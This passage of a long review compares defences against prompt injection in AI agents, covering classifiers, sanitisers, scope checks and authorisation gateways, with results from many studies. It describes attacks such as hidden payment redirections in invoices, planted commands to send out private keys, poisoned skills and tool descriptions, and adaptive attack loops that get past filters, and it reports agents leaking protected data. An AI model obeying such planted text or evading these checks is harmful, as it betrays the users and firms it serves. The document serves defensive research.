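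Limiting length works less well. ChannelGuard shortens borderline texts to two sentences, on the assumption that this makes them safe. Only 77% of the shortened user requests were safe on GPT-5, 51% on Qwen and 41% on Llama, because the malicious instruction sometimes survived. All shortened tool results tested were safe. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues suggest that the gate on the user's request should only block or pass requests, though they did not test this.

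### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score text as harmless or malicious. It is fast, uses little compute, and needs no list of phrases, but it tends to do badly on both harmless text and attacks that are unlike its training examples.

Chen and colleagues tested several injection detectors on 1,000 synthetic web pages, half of which contained injected instructions. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 93.4% of the injections, but its precision (the share of alarms that were real) was only 53.6%, which means it also flagged about 81% of the harmless pages. The second version raised very few false alarms but caught only 2.6% of the injections.

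*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems on AgentDojo. A classifier from the company ProtectAI flagged 28.4% of clean tool results and missed 22.0% of contaminated ones. Under attack, the agent completed 29.7% of its tasks with the classifier and 64.3% with no defence.

DataSentinel asks a fine-tuned language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model doesn't return the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text, so DataSentinel flags the text. In the same AgentDojo test, it flagged only 0.1% of clean results but missed 48.8% of contaminated ones.

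### A language model that finds and removes the passage

PromptArmor needs no training at all. Before the agent reads a tool result, a general-purpose language model, which Shi and colleagues call the guardrail model, goes through it in three steps:

1. The guardrail model answers whether the text contains a prompt injection.
2. If it does, the model quotes the injected passage.
3. Ordinary code finds that passage in the original text and deletes it, and the agent gets the rest.

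Models often change spaces or punctuation when they quote, so the code searches for the quoted words in order and allows any characters between them. This loose search could in principle delete legitimate text along with the attack. Unlike blocking, deleting the attack means the agent can still finish the job. The invoice assistant, for example, paid the visible account once the hidden line was gone.

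The test used all 629 attack cases in AgentDojo's first version, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four styles of fixed attack. It counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four styles worked.

| Guardrail model | Clean tool results flagged | Contaminated results missed | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
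| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

These figures are excellent, and the false alarm rates are far below those of the trained classifiers. Shi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorised AgentDojo. They gave it the beginnings of test items and compared its continuations with the originals. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation.

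Detection accuracy depends heavily on the guardrail model. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of contaminated results when its prompt didn't define "prompt injection". Adding a definition reduced the misses but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11.2%. Among the open Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 75.7% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first.

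PromptArmor did much worse in an outside test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used Qwen3-8B as PromptArmor's guardrail model on three other fixed test sets, and it detected 21%, 28% and 32% of the attacks. Shi and colleagues had found that the same model detected between 73% and 84% on AgentDojo. A stronger guardrail model would probably do better on all of these sets, but such a large gap for one model suggests that AgentDojo's attacks are unusually easy to detect.

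Shi and colleagues also claim that PromptArmor withstands adaptive attacks. They tested agents protected by PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a tool that generates attack templates and improves them according to how often they succeed. They kept the five best templates, and the attack success rate was 0.34%.

The paper's own figures suggest that this attack was not very adaptive and that AgentVigil had not learned to get past the guardrail model. PromptArmor missed 4.9% of the injections that AgentVigil had developed against undefended agents, but only 2.3% of those it had developed against PromptArmor. The adapted templates were also weaker against undefended agents, with a success rate of 37.0% compared with 70.5% for the others.

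Kim and colleagues warn that a sanitiser may remove safety instructions that a later check relies on.

### Screening the request or the answer

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues used separate language models as screens in two arrangements. In one, a coordinator classifies the user's input and returns a standard refusal if it looks like an attack, so the input never reaches the main model. In the other, the main model answers first and a guard then checks the answer for policy violations, secrets and wrong formatting.

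They collected 55 attacks in eight categories and tested ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, both small and old by current standards. The paper reports 400 evaluations and complete mitigation, but half of those runs had no defence and another 100 tested the pattern filter described above. That leaves 50 defended runs each for the coordinator and the guard. No attacks succeeded in those runs, compared with 10 of 50 undefended runs for the coordinator and 15 of 50 for the guard.

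Zero successes in 50 independent runs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The runs were probably not independent, because each arrangement had only 15 different attacks. If the effective sample size is 15, the upper limit is about 22%. Many of the attacks were also ineffective even without a defence. Plain orders to ignore the system prompt, for instance, mostly failed.

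More seriously, the paper gives no false refusal rate, although it says the system preserved full functionality for legitimate queries. A coordinator that refused every request would have got the same score. The crude pattern filter also reached 0%, so the experiment provides no evidence that the extra models add anything. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues list adaptive and indirect attacks as open problems.

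### A guard that reads the page beside the agent

Web agents are also difficult to protect because an injected instruction can be in the page's code, its screenshot, or both. Chen and colleagues trained a guard called WebAgentGuard that receives the user's instruction, a screenshot and the visible text from the page code. It runs while the agent chooses its next action. If the guard raises an alarm, the system asks the user whether to continue, and ends the task if the user refuses. The larger version took 3.2 seconds per step and the agents took between 5.4 and 7.7, so the guard adds no waiting time unless it raises an alarm.

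GPT-5 generated web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles as training data, and the team inserted unrelated instructions into some of them. On 1,000 unseen pages from the same generator, the larger guard caught 98.4% of the injections with no false alarms. GPT-4.1 caught 49.8% without special training.

Results on other people's attacks are more informative. The guard caught 87.6% and 93.7% of the attacks in two published collections, which can't be used to measure false alarms because they contain only attacks. On a third set, made by adding malicious pop-ups to popular websites, it caught 90.2% of the attacks. The published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 8% of the harmless pages in that set. If false alarms were independent, an agent that visits ten harmless pages would have a 57% chance of at least one.

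False alarms reduced the agents' usefulness on ordinary web tasks. Chen and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though it was larger for shopping, which takes more steps. Agents recovered part of the loss when the user could confirm a wrongly flagged page once, but the user then had to judge whether the page was safe.

With the guard in place, almost no attacks on two working agents succeeded. On imitation Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, attacks on an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 84–97% of cases without the guard and in none with the larger guard. For an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 17–37% to 0–1.7%.

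Chen and colleagues also attacked the guard itself by adding a sentence that told it to report the page as safe. This improved detection in most cases, presumably because the sentence was so conspicuous. They used only one fixed sentence, so the test is weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who tries many. In the two failures they examined closely, the guard identified the injected instruction early in its reasoning but later overlooked it and classified the page as harmless.

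### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against attackers who make many attempts. Four are filters of the kind described above: ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Two more, DataSentinel and MELON, try to detect injections with a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The other six change the prompt or retrain the model. Some of the twelve are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model misbehave.

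The automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. For the filters, a language model did the revising and another scored its progress, with a limit of 800 attempts per case. The attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. The test used 80 AgentDojo cases from the workspace, Slack and travel settings. The results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro were as follows:

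| Filter | Benign utility | Success of the standard attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| ProtectAI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard appears perfect against the standard attack but fails in 71% of cases against the adaptive one. It is still the most resistant of the four filters, but the agent completes barely half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard barely reduces utility because it filters out very little. The filters slow the attacker down, but an increase from 13 attempts to 46 is a small obstacle for a program.

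Designs that rely more on secrecy did no better. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the data, and flags the data if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The adaptive attack succeeded against MELON in 89% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker could redirect the model about as well with DataSentinel in place as with no defence.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the same systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defences were running. In the 29 cases that both the competitors and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every case. Most individual submissions failed, which illustrates the earlier point about repeated attempts.

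Nasr and colleagues attribute the filters' failures to the wording of the successful attacks. Many of these attacks don't look harmful or openly override the user's request, so a filter that caught them would also have to block a lot of ordinary text. The polite note about Northfield's new bank account is hard to filter for the same reason.

PromptArmor was not among the twelve defences tested, so these results do not refute it. They do show that its own adaptive test can prove little, because several of the defences that broke had also been reported to have error rates near zero.

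### How far the adaptive results reach

The attacker had unrealistic advantages, since a criminal who emails a firm can't see the filter's confidence score or send 800 versions without anyone noticing. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that any single mechanism is open to evasion once the attacker has access to the model's internals or the filter's decision boundary. It recommends using several detectors that work in different ways, because an attacker then has to evade all of them at once.

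The objection has some force. The rewriting attack by Ma and colleagues, which had less feedback, succeeded against PIGuard in 28% of cases, well below 71%. The comparison is rough because the agents were different, but attackers with less information probably succeed less often. Even so, 28% is far too high for a filter that is the only protection for payments. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when several guardrails ran together. Truly independent detectors might do better, and there is a hint of this in ChannelGuard's comparison. On the two open models, a classifier based on Claude stopped all the reworded attacks that the phrase list had missed, though 43% still succeeded on GPT-5.

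Newer models are harder to attack, with or without a filter. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. According to the paper, earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare against because few teams publish implementations that others can run.

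### What a fixed test set can show

A fixed set of attacks can show that a filter is bad. If PromptGuard lets through nearly every standard attack in AgentDojo, no further test is needed. A fixed set is also useful for checking that an update hasn't made a filter worse. A good score is much weaker evidence that a filter works, as the results for PIGuard and MELON show.

A fixed set of harmless text can give a reliable false refusal rate, because ordinary senders, unlike attackers, don't adapt their messages to the filter. The text must resemble what the agent will read, though, and most of the sets above don't resemble a company's inbox. Because attacks are rare among ordinary inputs, the difference between PromptArmor's false refusal rate of 0.56% and ProtectAI's 28.4% may matter more to a firm than any difference in detection. A firm can measure its own rate by running the filter for a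 month without blocking anything and having someone read a sample of the messages it flags.

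## Experiments on checks of task scope

A scope check can only be as good as its description of what the agent should do. The agent's owner can write this description once for the check to apply to every request (a fixed scope), or the checker can work out from each request what the agent needs to do (a derived scope).

The invoice assistant's job is to pay suppliers, so a fixed scope would have allowed the payment to account 7731 even though the clerk had asked only for a summary. A scope derived from the clerk's request would have excluded the payment. But a fixed scope is easier to write, test and run quickly, and it stops requests that the assistant was never meant to handle.

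### A fixed scope for each agent

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed-scope check that Uber runs in production. Each agent has an allowlist that describes in plain language the requests and answers that belong to its job, and it can also have a blocklist of things to refuse. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the lists and the user's message and outputs a single token meaning allow or block. The model checks the agent's answer in the same way before the user sees it.

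Another language model drafts an allowlist by reading the agent's program, prompts and tools and inferring which requests the agent supports. The check then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, and legitimate requests missing from the list go into the next version.

Pal and colleagues tested this on PAGE, a benchmark of 2,180 messages for assistants in AgentDojo's four settings. Some of its out-of-scope messages would be valid requests to a different assistant, such as a flight booking sent to the banking agent. The results below exclude messages that mix legitimate and illegitimate requests.

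| What the checking model receives | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist did badly on its own because nobody can list everything that lies outside an agent's job. Using it alongside the allowlist stopped slightly more attacks than the allowlist alone but more than doubled the false refusals. Since most messages are harmless, the extra false refusals usually outweigh the benefit of stopping those few attacks.

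The revised allowlist may look a little better here than it is, because Pal and colleagues revised it by studying the first version's mistakes and then compared both versions on the same messages. They also ran a validation on held-out data. By the company's own figures, the false refusal rate in production is below 1%, and fewer than 2% of the messages that should be blocked get through.

The revised allowlist also blocked 92.2% of the mixed messages, in which an out-of-scope or malicious demand follows a legitimate request. Blocking the whole message is safe, but the user loses the legitimate part too. A sanitiser like PromptArmor would try to delete only the demand.

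A fixed list also takes little compute to apply. About 93% of the text the checking model reads is the same for every request, so the system can process it once and reuse the result. In load tests on a single accelerator, the median check took between 19 and 25 milliseconds.

None of this measures protection against indirect injection. Pal and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the user, and their check reads only the user's message and the final answer. If instructions in an email made the agent send a payment, the payment would be sent before the check ran. They list checking tool calls as future work.

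### Legitimate questions that look out of scope

False refusals are the main drawback of a narrow scope. In *Carolina Guide*, Torkian and Zhou (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. It refuses to recommend courses, speculate about things such as policy changes, or handle personal data. They found that such strict rules often reject a valid question because it contains a word associated with a forbidden topic. As a hypothetical example, the rules might reject a student's question about where the policy on recommended course loads is published because it sounds like a request for advice.

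As a remedy, when the assistant rejects a student's question as out of scope, it extracts the relevant keywords and searches the university's policy documents for them. If it finds a match, it shows the student one or more rephrased questions, and clicking on one submits it as a new query. This adds about 150 milliseconds. The scope stays as strict as before because the assistant answers only the rephrased question.

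Torkian and Zhou have not yet tested with students whether the suggestions help. In a small test of the refusals, the assistant answered 14 of 15 harmless questions and refused 12 of 14 unsafe ones. One false refusal in 15 is compatible with a true false-refusal rate between about 0.2% and 32%. The test contained no prompt injections. The remedy also needs someone at the screen to click, and an agent that processes invoices overnight has no one there.

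### Judging each action against the request

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its design with two earlier ones that derive the scope from the current request. Task Shield, from 2024, extracts the instructions in the user's request and blocks any action that does not contribute to at least one of them. It should therefore stop the payment that the agent proposes when the clerk wants only a summary.

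MELON, the detector from the previous section, instead tests what caused an action by running the agent a second time without the user's task. If the agent still proposes the payment, the email must have prompted it, because a payment that the clerk asked for should disappear once the clerk's request is hidden.

This reasoning can fail when the injected instruction depends on the user's request. Suppose the email says that any payment to Northfield should go to account 7731. With the clerk's request hidden, the agent has no payment to make, so the malicious call may never appear in the second run. As the previous section showed, adaptive attacks usually get past MELON.

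Task Shield relies on a language model to judge whether an action belongs to the task, and models are not especially good at this in subtle cases. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrail models on 324 actions proposed by agents that operate a desktop computer. People labelled each action as allowed, unrelated to the user's instruction or unsafe, and the best guardrail model chose the same label in 79.9% of cases.

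They also ran 45 complete tasks in which the user's instruction was harmless but the agent could do damage by carrying it out carelessly, for example by overwriting a file it should have left alone. An agent working alone completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. The best guardrail reduced unsafe completions from 17 tasks to 15 (33.3%) and didn't change the number of safe completions. These tasks had no attackers, and a planted order to send out a password is presumably easier to spot than this kind of carelessness. But the tasks do show that an action can serve the user's request and still be harmful, and a check that only tests relevance will miss it.

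### Writing the rules before reading anything

ClawGuard also uses a language model to work out what the task requires, but it does so at the start, before the agent has read any outside text. Ordinary code then enforces the result. The process has four steps:

1. The operator sets baseline rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on reading stored credentials.
2. When a request arrives, the agent's own model writes rules for that task. They list which tools and shell commands, which files and which network addresses the agent may or may not use. The model has instructions to leave out every permission the task doesn't need.
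3. The user reviews the task rules, changes them if necessary and confirms them. The user can't change the baseline rules.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the call against both sets of rules.

A call usually has several elements to check, such as the name of the tool, a file path and a web address. Each element *x* gets a verdict of its own:

- Block, if *x* matches an entry on a blacklist, even if it also matches a whitelist.
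- Allow, if *x* matches only a whitelist.
- Ambiguous, if *x* matches neither.

ClawGuard then applies the most restrictive verdict on any element to the whole call. It blocks the call if any element is blacklisted, and lets it run without asking only if every element is whitelisted. If the call is ambiguous, the agent pauses and asks the user. ClawGuard blocks the call if the user rejects it or doesn't answer in time. The agent also asks the user about shell commands that look disguised, for instance because they contain Base64. An audit log records each decision.

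Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to summarise the three most recent blog posts on a page and save the summary in a reports folder. The rules for this task allow the agent to fetch that page, read and write files, and use the reports folder, but forbid shell commands. One of the baseline rules forbids access to the folder that holds the computer's private keys.

The agent fetches the posts without interruption. The third post contains a planted command to read the user's private key, send it to an outside address, and then delete the folder with the keys. The model follows the command and proposes a shell command. ClawGuard blocks it under both the task rules, which forbid shell commands, and the baseline rules, which forbid access to the key. It also blocks the deletion. The agent then saves the summary in the reports folder, as the user wanted.

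A small change to the attack shows why the ambiguous verdict is needed. Suppose the post had contained an instruction to fetch a page at an unknown address, with some of the user's data in the link. Fetching pages is on the whitelist, but the address is on neither list, so the call as a whole is ambiguous and the user has to decide. The attacker might do better with an address on the blog's own site, because in the example the agent can fetch other pages there without asking.

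Rules of this kind would block the payment when the clerk wants only a summary, but they would have to allow the payment tool when the clerk asks to have the Northfield invoice paid. ClawGuard's rules cover tools, commands, files and network addresses, so they wouldn't normally check an account number, and the payment to 7731 would go through.

### What ClawGuard stopped

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five language models inside OpenClaw, an open framework for agents. They rebuilt MELON and Task Shield in the same framework for comparison. They measured the defence success rate, the share of attacks that the system prevents.

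Three of the six attack collections, including AgentDojo, put malicious instructions in web pages, documents and other retrieved content. These attacks were too easy to resist. With no defence, every model resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in each collection, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them. The paper's introduction reports that ClawGuard reached 100% on all three collections with every model, but the results table shows 99.08% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 99.82% for Qwen3.5 on one of them, InjecAgent. The error matters little, since the difference is six successful attacks in total. More importantly, all the attacks were fixed, so a high score doesn't mean that these models are safe from an attacker who adapts.

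The other three collections place the attack where the agent normally finds instructions. SkillInject uses skills, which are files of instructions and scripts that people download to give an agent new abilities. MCPTox hides instructions in the descriptions of MCP tools, and MCPSecurityBench contains other attacks through MCP tools. The table gives averages over the five models. Those for MELON and Task Shield are calculated from the results for each model.

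| Attack collection | No defence | MELON | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (84 attacks) | 56.67% | 60.48% | 69.52% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox (438 attacks) | 62.10% | 70.32% | 80.00% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench (280 attacks) | 75.86% | 83.43% | 89.14% | 94.21% |

ClawGuard clearly helped and beat Task Shield by an average of 10.57 percentage points. Some caution about the comparison is reasonable because the ClawGuard team built its own versions of the rival systems. Its version of MELON, for example, worked from the logs after each run had finished.

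The averages also hide large differences between models. On SkillInject, ClawGuard raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 25.00% to 77.38%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 could only rise from 97.62% to 100%. In all three collections, Claude with no defence did at least as well as any of the other four models with ClawGuard. A company that can choose its model might therefore gain more from that choice than from adding ClawGuard.

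On SkillInject, defence success rose by 30 points with ClawGuard, but roughly 4 of those points came from fewer timeouts rather than from blocking attacks. Runs that hit the time limit count as neither a successful attack nor a successful defence. The average attack success rate fell by about 26 points, from about 34% to about 8%.

Attacks in tool descriptions also cast doubt on the assumption that the rules come only from the user's request. The agent's model reads these descriptions while it plans, before it calls any tool. If they are in the model's context when it writes the rules, the attacker's text could influence the rules too.

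The attacks that still worked on SkillInject are instructive. They didn't make the agent call a forbidden tool. One skill for reviewing websites told the agent to give environmentally friendly sites a high score without reviewing them. Another, for editing documents, told it to delete paragraphs that mention words such as "climate" or "diversity" and presented this as company policy. The agent used the right tools on the right files and produced a corrupted result. No rule about tools, files and addresses could have caught this. (Zhao and colleagues count six such failures on GPT-5.4 and say that all the models shared them, although their table implies five on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude.)

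The ClawGuard experiments also included 283 suspicious skills from a public marketplace. With ClawGuard in place, the strongest models blocked nearly all attempts in several categories. With the weakest model in each category, about a third of the attempts to steal data, gain extra privileges or take unauthorised actions still got through. ClawGuard uses the agent's own model to inspect skills and write the task rules, so it protects less well when that model is weak.

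### The missing user

In the attack tests, ClawGuard automatically denied every ambiguous call. Zhao and colleagues call this setting conservative because it blocks the most. But it also prevents users from approving malicious calls by mistake, which is a danger if people approve most requests without reading them. The defence success rates therefore don't account for this mistake.

Automatic denial reduces how much ordinary work an agent completes, as measured on operating-system, web and programming tasks without attacks. "Utility kept" is the number of tasks an agent completed with ClawGuard as a share of the number it completed without it.

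| Type of task | Utility kept, all ambiguous calls denied | Utility kept, up to three approvals per task |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Web | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| Programming | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Average | 87.4% | 95.1% |

Utility fell most on web tasks, probably because browsing agents often need addresses that can't be predicted from the request. Stronger models lost less utility. When every ambiguous call was denied, utility fell by 8.1% for GPT-5.4 and by 21.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 most likely lost less because it wrote more precise rules. ClawGuard increased token use by about 5%.

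A company can't combine the best figures from the two experiments. The defence success rates come from a setting with no approvals, in which the agent keeps 87.4% of its utility. The 95.1% figure requires someone to grant approvals. The experiments didn't measure how many attacks would succeed if real people granted them, how often a user would be interrupted in a normal week, or whether a clerk could tell from a list of file paths and web addresses that the proposed rules were too generous.

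The attack results also depend on an automatic judgement, since GPT-5.4, one of the five models under test, classified each attack as successful or not from the record of the run. AgentDojo's own scoring avoids this problem by using fixed code.

### Correcting the agent instead of stopping it

A blocked call can leave the user's task unfinished. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that can also send the agent an explanation, such as a note that a required argument is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again. If the call still fails the check after two retries, the guardrail blocks it permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history of the exchange.

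Three checks, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, run on every proposed tool call. They look for invalid arguments, necessary tools that the agent has skipped, and irrelevant or redundant calls. The third comes closest to a task-scope check.

Naik and colleagues ran 580 scenarios on an agent built with Claude Opus 4.5. Without the guardrail, the agent failed 151 of them. The guardrail turned 30 of those failures into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 scenarios that had succeeded without it. Across six models, the guardrail raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the score by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and the guardrail did better for every model.

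These figures mainly measure correct tool use. Fewer than a third of the scenarios contained any deliberate disturbance, and prompt injection was only one of five kinds, along with others such as error messages and missing data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the results, so the guardrail and the judge may miss the same errors. The judge disagreed with human reviewers in 4 of 60 sampled cases (6.7%), much more than the 0.5% false refusal rate it was used to measure.

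Correcting the agent is an attractive response to an action outside the task. Suppose a malicious note leads an invoice assistant to propose a payment when its task is to write a summary. If the guardrail tells the assistant that a summary doesn't require a payment, it can drop the payment and finish the summary. However, the note is still in the assistant's context and might make it propose the payment again, which is a good reason to limit retries.

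*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Oracle with four possible verdicts: allow, reflect (let the action proceed but send the agent corrective feedback), confirm with the user, and block. The most restrictive verdict takes precedence, as in ClawGuard. An intent check tests whether the user's request and the context support a proposed action. It applies only to actions that change something, so the agent can read data without triggering it. Two other checks screen the user's input and tool results for injections. All three use a separate model, Gemma 4, whatever model the agent runs on.

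Across six benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8% for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra. With two other models, the rate fell to 4.2% and 8.8%. Performance on harmless tasks stayed within the margin of error of the undefended agent's. ToolSafe, a rival guardrail for tool calls, stopped more attacks on one benchmark, but it reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed by more than the margin of error.

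It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the intent check, because Kachuee and colleagues switched the three checks on and off together. The three by themselves brought the rate down to 7.8%. But more than half of MAS-Guard's overall improvement came from a single benchmark, OverThink, in which planted puzzles make a model waste effort while it answers a question. The agent in that test takes no harmful action that an intent check could stop, so the improvement there presumably came from the injection detectors.

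MAS-Guard also gives each agent a charter, a fixed scope that describes its role and the subjects its messages may cover. Adding model-based checks against these charters to the three checks lowered the attack success rate from 7.8% to 5.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases, so they probably fit the tests better than a company's first charters would fit its own work.

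In one test from education, a task about a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's individual records. The three checks let the request through, possibly because reading records changes nothing. The charter check blocked it because it went beyond the agent's role. Here the fixed scope caught what the check against the user's request had missed, whereas the invoice assistant needed a derived scope to catch a payment that its job would have allowed.

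## Experiments on checks of authorisation

A policy engine can check the clerk's €5,000 limit against a table, but sometimes the only evidence of permission is a sentence in an email or a handover note, which a person or a language model has to interpret.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Before a service can decide what a caller may do, it has to authenticate the caller, or establish who it is. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that when an agent works for a person, the service must authenticate both. It must confirm the identity of the agent's software, identify the user, and record which permissions the user has passed on to the agent.

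Many agents skip the second step and act as the user, so the service can't distinguish the clerk's actions from the agent's. South instead recommends a delegated grant, in which the agent presents its own identity together with proof that the clerk has given it limited permissions.

The usual standard for such grants is OAuth, which lets a user give a program access to part of an account without sharing the password. The user approves a list of permissions, known as scopes, and a server then issues a token that the program presents with each request. MCP's first design had no authentication, but its developers have since settled on OAuth 2.1. An OAuth scope is a label such as "read email" or "create payments". It is unrelated to task scope and is usually too coarse to specify a €5,000 limit or a payee.

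A token expires after a set time, and the user or the firm can revoke it sooner. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token, but an agent's task may take hours or days and outlast the token. If the software renews the token automatically, the agent keeps its access without supervision. Asking the user again each time is safer in theory, but South expects users to face thousands of such requests.

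A request can fail an authorisation check for four different reasons, shown here with the invented invoice assistant:

| What fails | Example | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A chat message claims to come from the finance manager, but someone else sent it | Who really sent the message |
| Tool | The clerk asks the assistant to edit the supplier register, which only managers may do | Which roles may use which tools |
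| Argument | The clerk asks for a payment of €18,400 | The limits on each argument |
| Grant | The clerk approves an invoice on behalf of a colleague whose leave, and with it the delegation, ended on Monday | Whether the grant is still valid |

### Reminding the agent of the rules

The simplest way to enforce permissions is to describe them in the prompt and ask the agent to respect them. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026; a different team from WebAgentGuard's) tested this in 208 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent works for one user but belongs to groups whose members have different permissions. Someone tries to obtain protected information by asking for it, planting instructions in a document, putting a false permission into the agent's memory, or combining several steps that look harmless individually.

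The team added an instruction to respect group boundaries and not disclose protected content, and tested it with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in two agent programs. The share of scenarios in which the agent disclosed protected information fell from 82.69% to 58.65% in OpenClaw but stayed at 96.15% in Hermes. The OpenClaw agent sometimes refused to write to a shared file but repeated protected details in its refusal. The Hermes agent often refused at first, then gave in when the requester persisted.

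DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had the highest disclosure rate of all the models in both programs, so a better model might follow the reminder more reliably. But without the reminder, even the best of the 13 combinations of model and program disclosed protected information in 29.33% of scenarios.

Many of these failures involved permissions that had changed. In 96 scenarios, someone joins or leaves a group or changes role, or groups merge, split or change how they share information. The agent receives notice of the change but often acts on the old situation. Of 795 failures that Chen and colleagues classified, 19.4% involved a permission that had been withdrawn. In another 29.9%, the agent carried on with an earlier job or transaction as though nothing had changed. Software that looks up the current permission before each disclosure wouldn't make this mistake, provided someone keeps the records up to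 date. *CoSec* found that reminders are unreliable, but it didn't test how well such software would do in the same scenarios.

### A gateway outside the agent's reach

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, a preprint by a single author, moves the decision out of the agent. The aiAuthZ gateway runs on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent can't read or change the rules. A request passes through six steps:

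1. The user's software signs every message. It uses a secret key to compute a code from the user's identity, the session, a digital fingerprint of the text, the time, and a random number that it never uses again.
2. The gateway computes the same code with its own copy of the key and compares the two. It rejects the message if the time is more than 300 seconds off or if it has seen the random number before. An attacker who copies a signed message therefore can't send it a second time.
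3. The first valid message ties the session to that user, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else. Every tool call must quote the identifier of the latest valid message, which stops working after a set time.
4. When the agent proposes a tool call, the gateway checks whether the user's role permits that tool. By default it denies any tool that the rules don't mention.
5. The gateway checks the call's arguments, such as file paths, web addresses, recipients and the amount of data to be written.
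6. The gateway counts the calls to each tool and denies those above a limit.

Each denial includes a reason, such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member`, which also goes into a log. Refusals at the fourth step are based on the tool and those at the fifth on an argument, so an investigator can tell them apart.

The signature matters when the attacker is someone other than the user. An attacker may claim in a shared channel that the owner has approved a command, and the model may treat this as true. The gateway ignores the claim because it takes the caller's identity only from the signature.

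### What aiAuthZ blocked

Kodathala first measured how often models attempt a forbidden action without a gateway. The eight attack scenarios came from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email, chat and shell access. Kodathala ran each attack five times on each of 15 models and counted it as attempted if the model proposed the dangerous call at least once.

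Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only three each. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four. Qwen3 Max faced only four attacks, because its provider's rate limits cut the test short, and refused one. Together the models attempted 44 of 116 attacks. With the gateway in place, none of the 44 reached a tool, so the residual success rate was 0% for every model.

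This result was certain in advance, because each attack needed a tool reserved for the owner and the test identified the caller to the gateway as a non-owner. Kodathala acknowledges that a rule denying a tool will obviously deny it, and says the value lies in getting the same outcome with any model. The gateway's decision also doesn't depend on how the attacker presents the request. In another experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an order to leak data placed in a log of about 500 tokens, but obeyed it in every longer log, up to 48,000 tokens. Across five models, the gateway blocked all 12 attempts.

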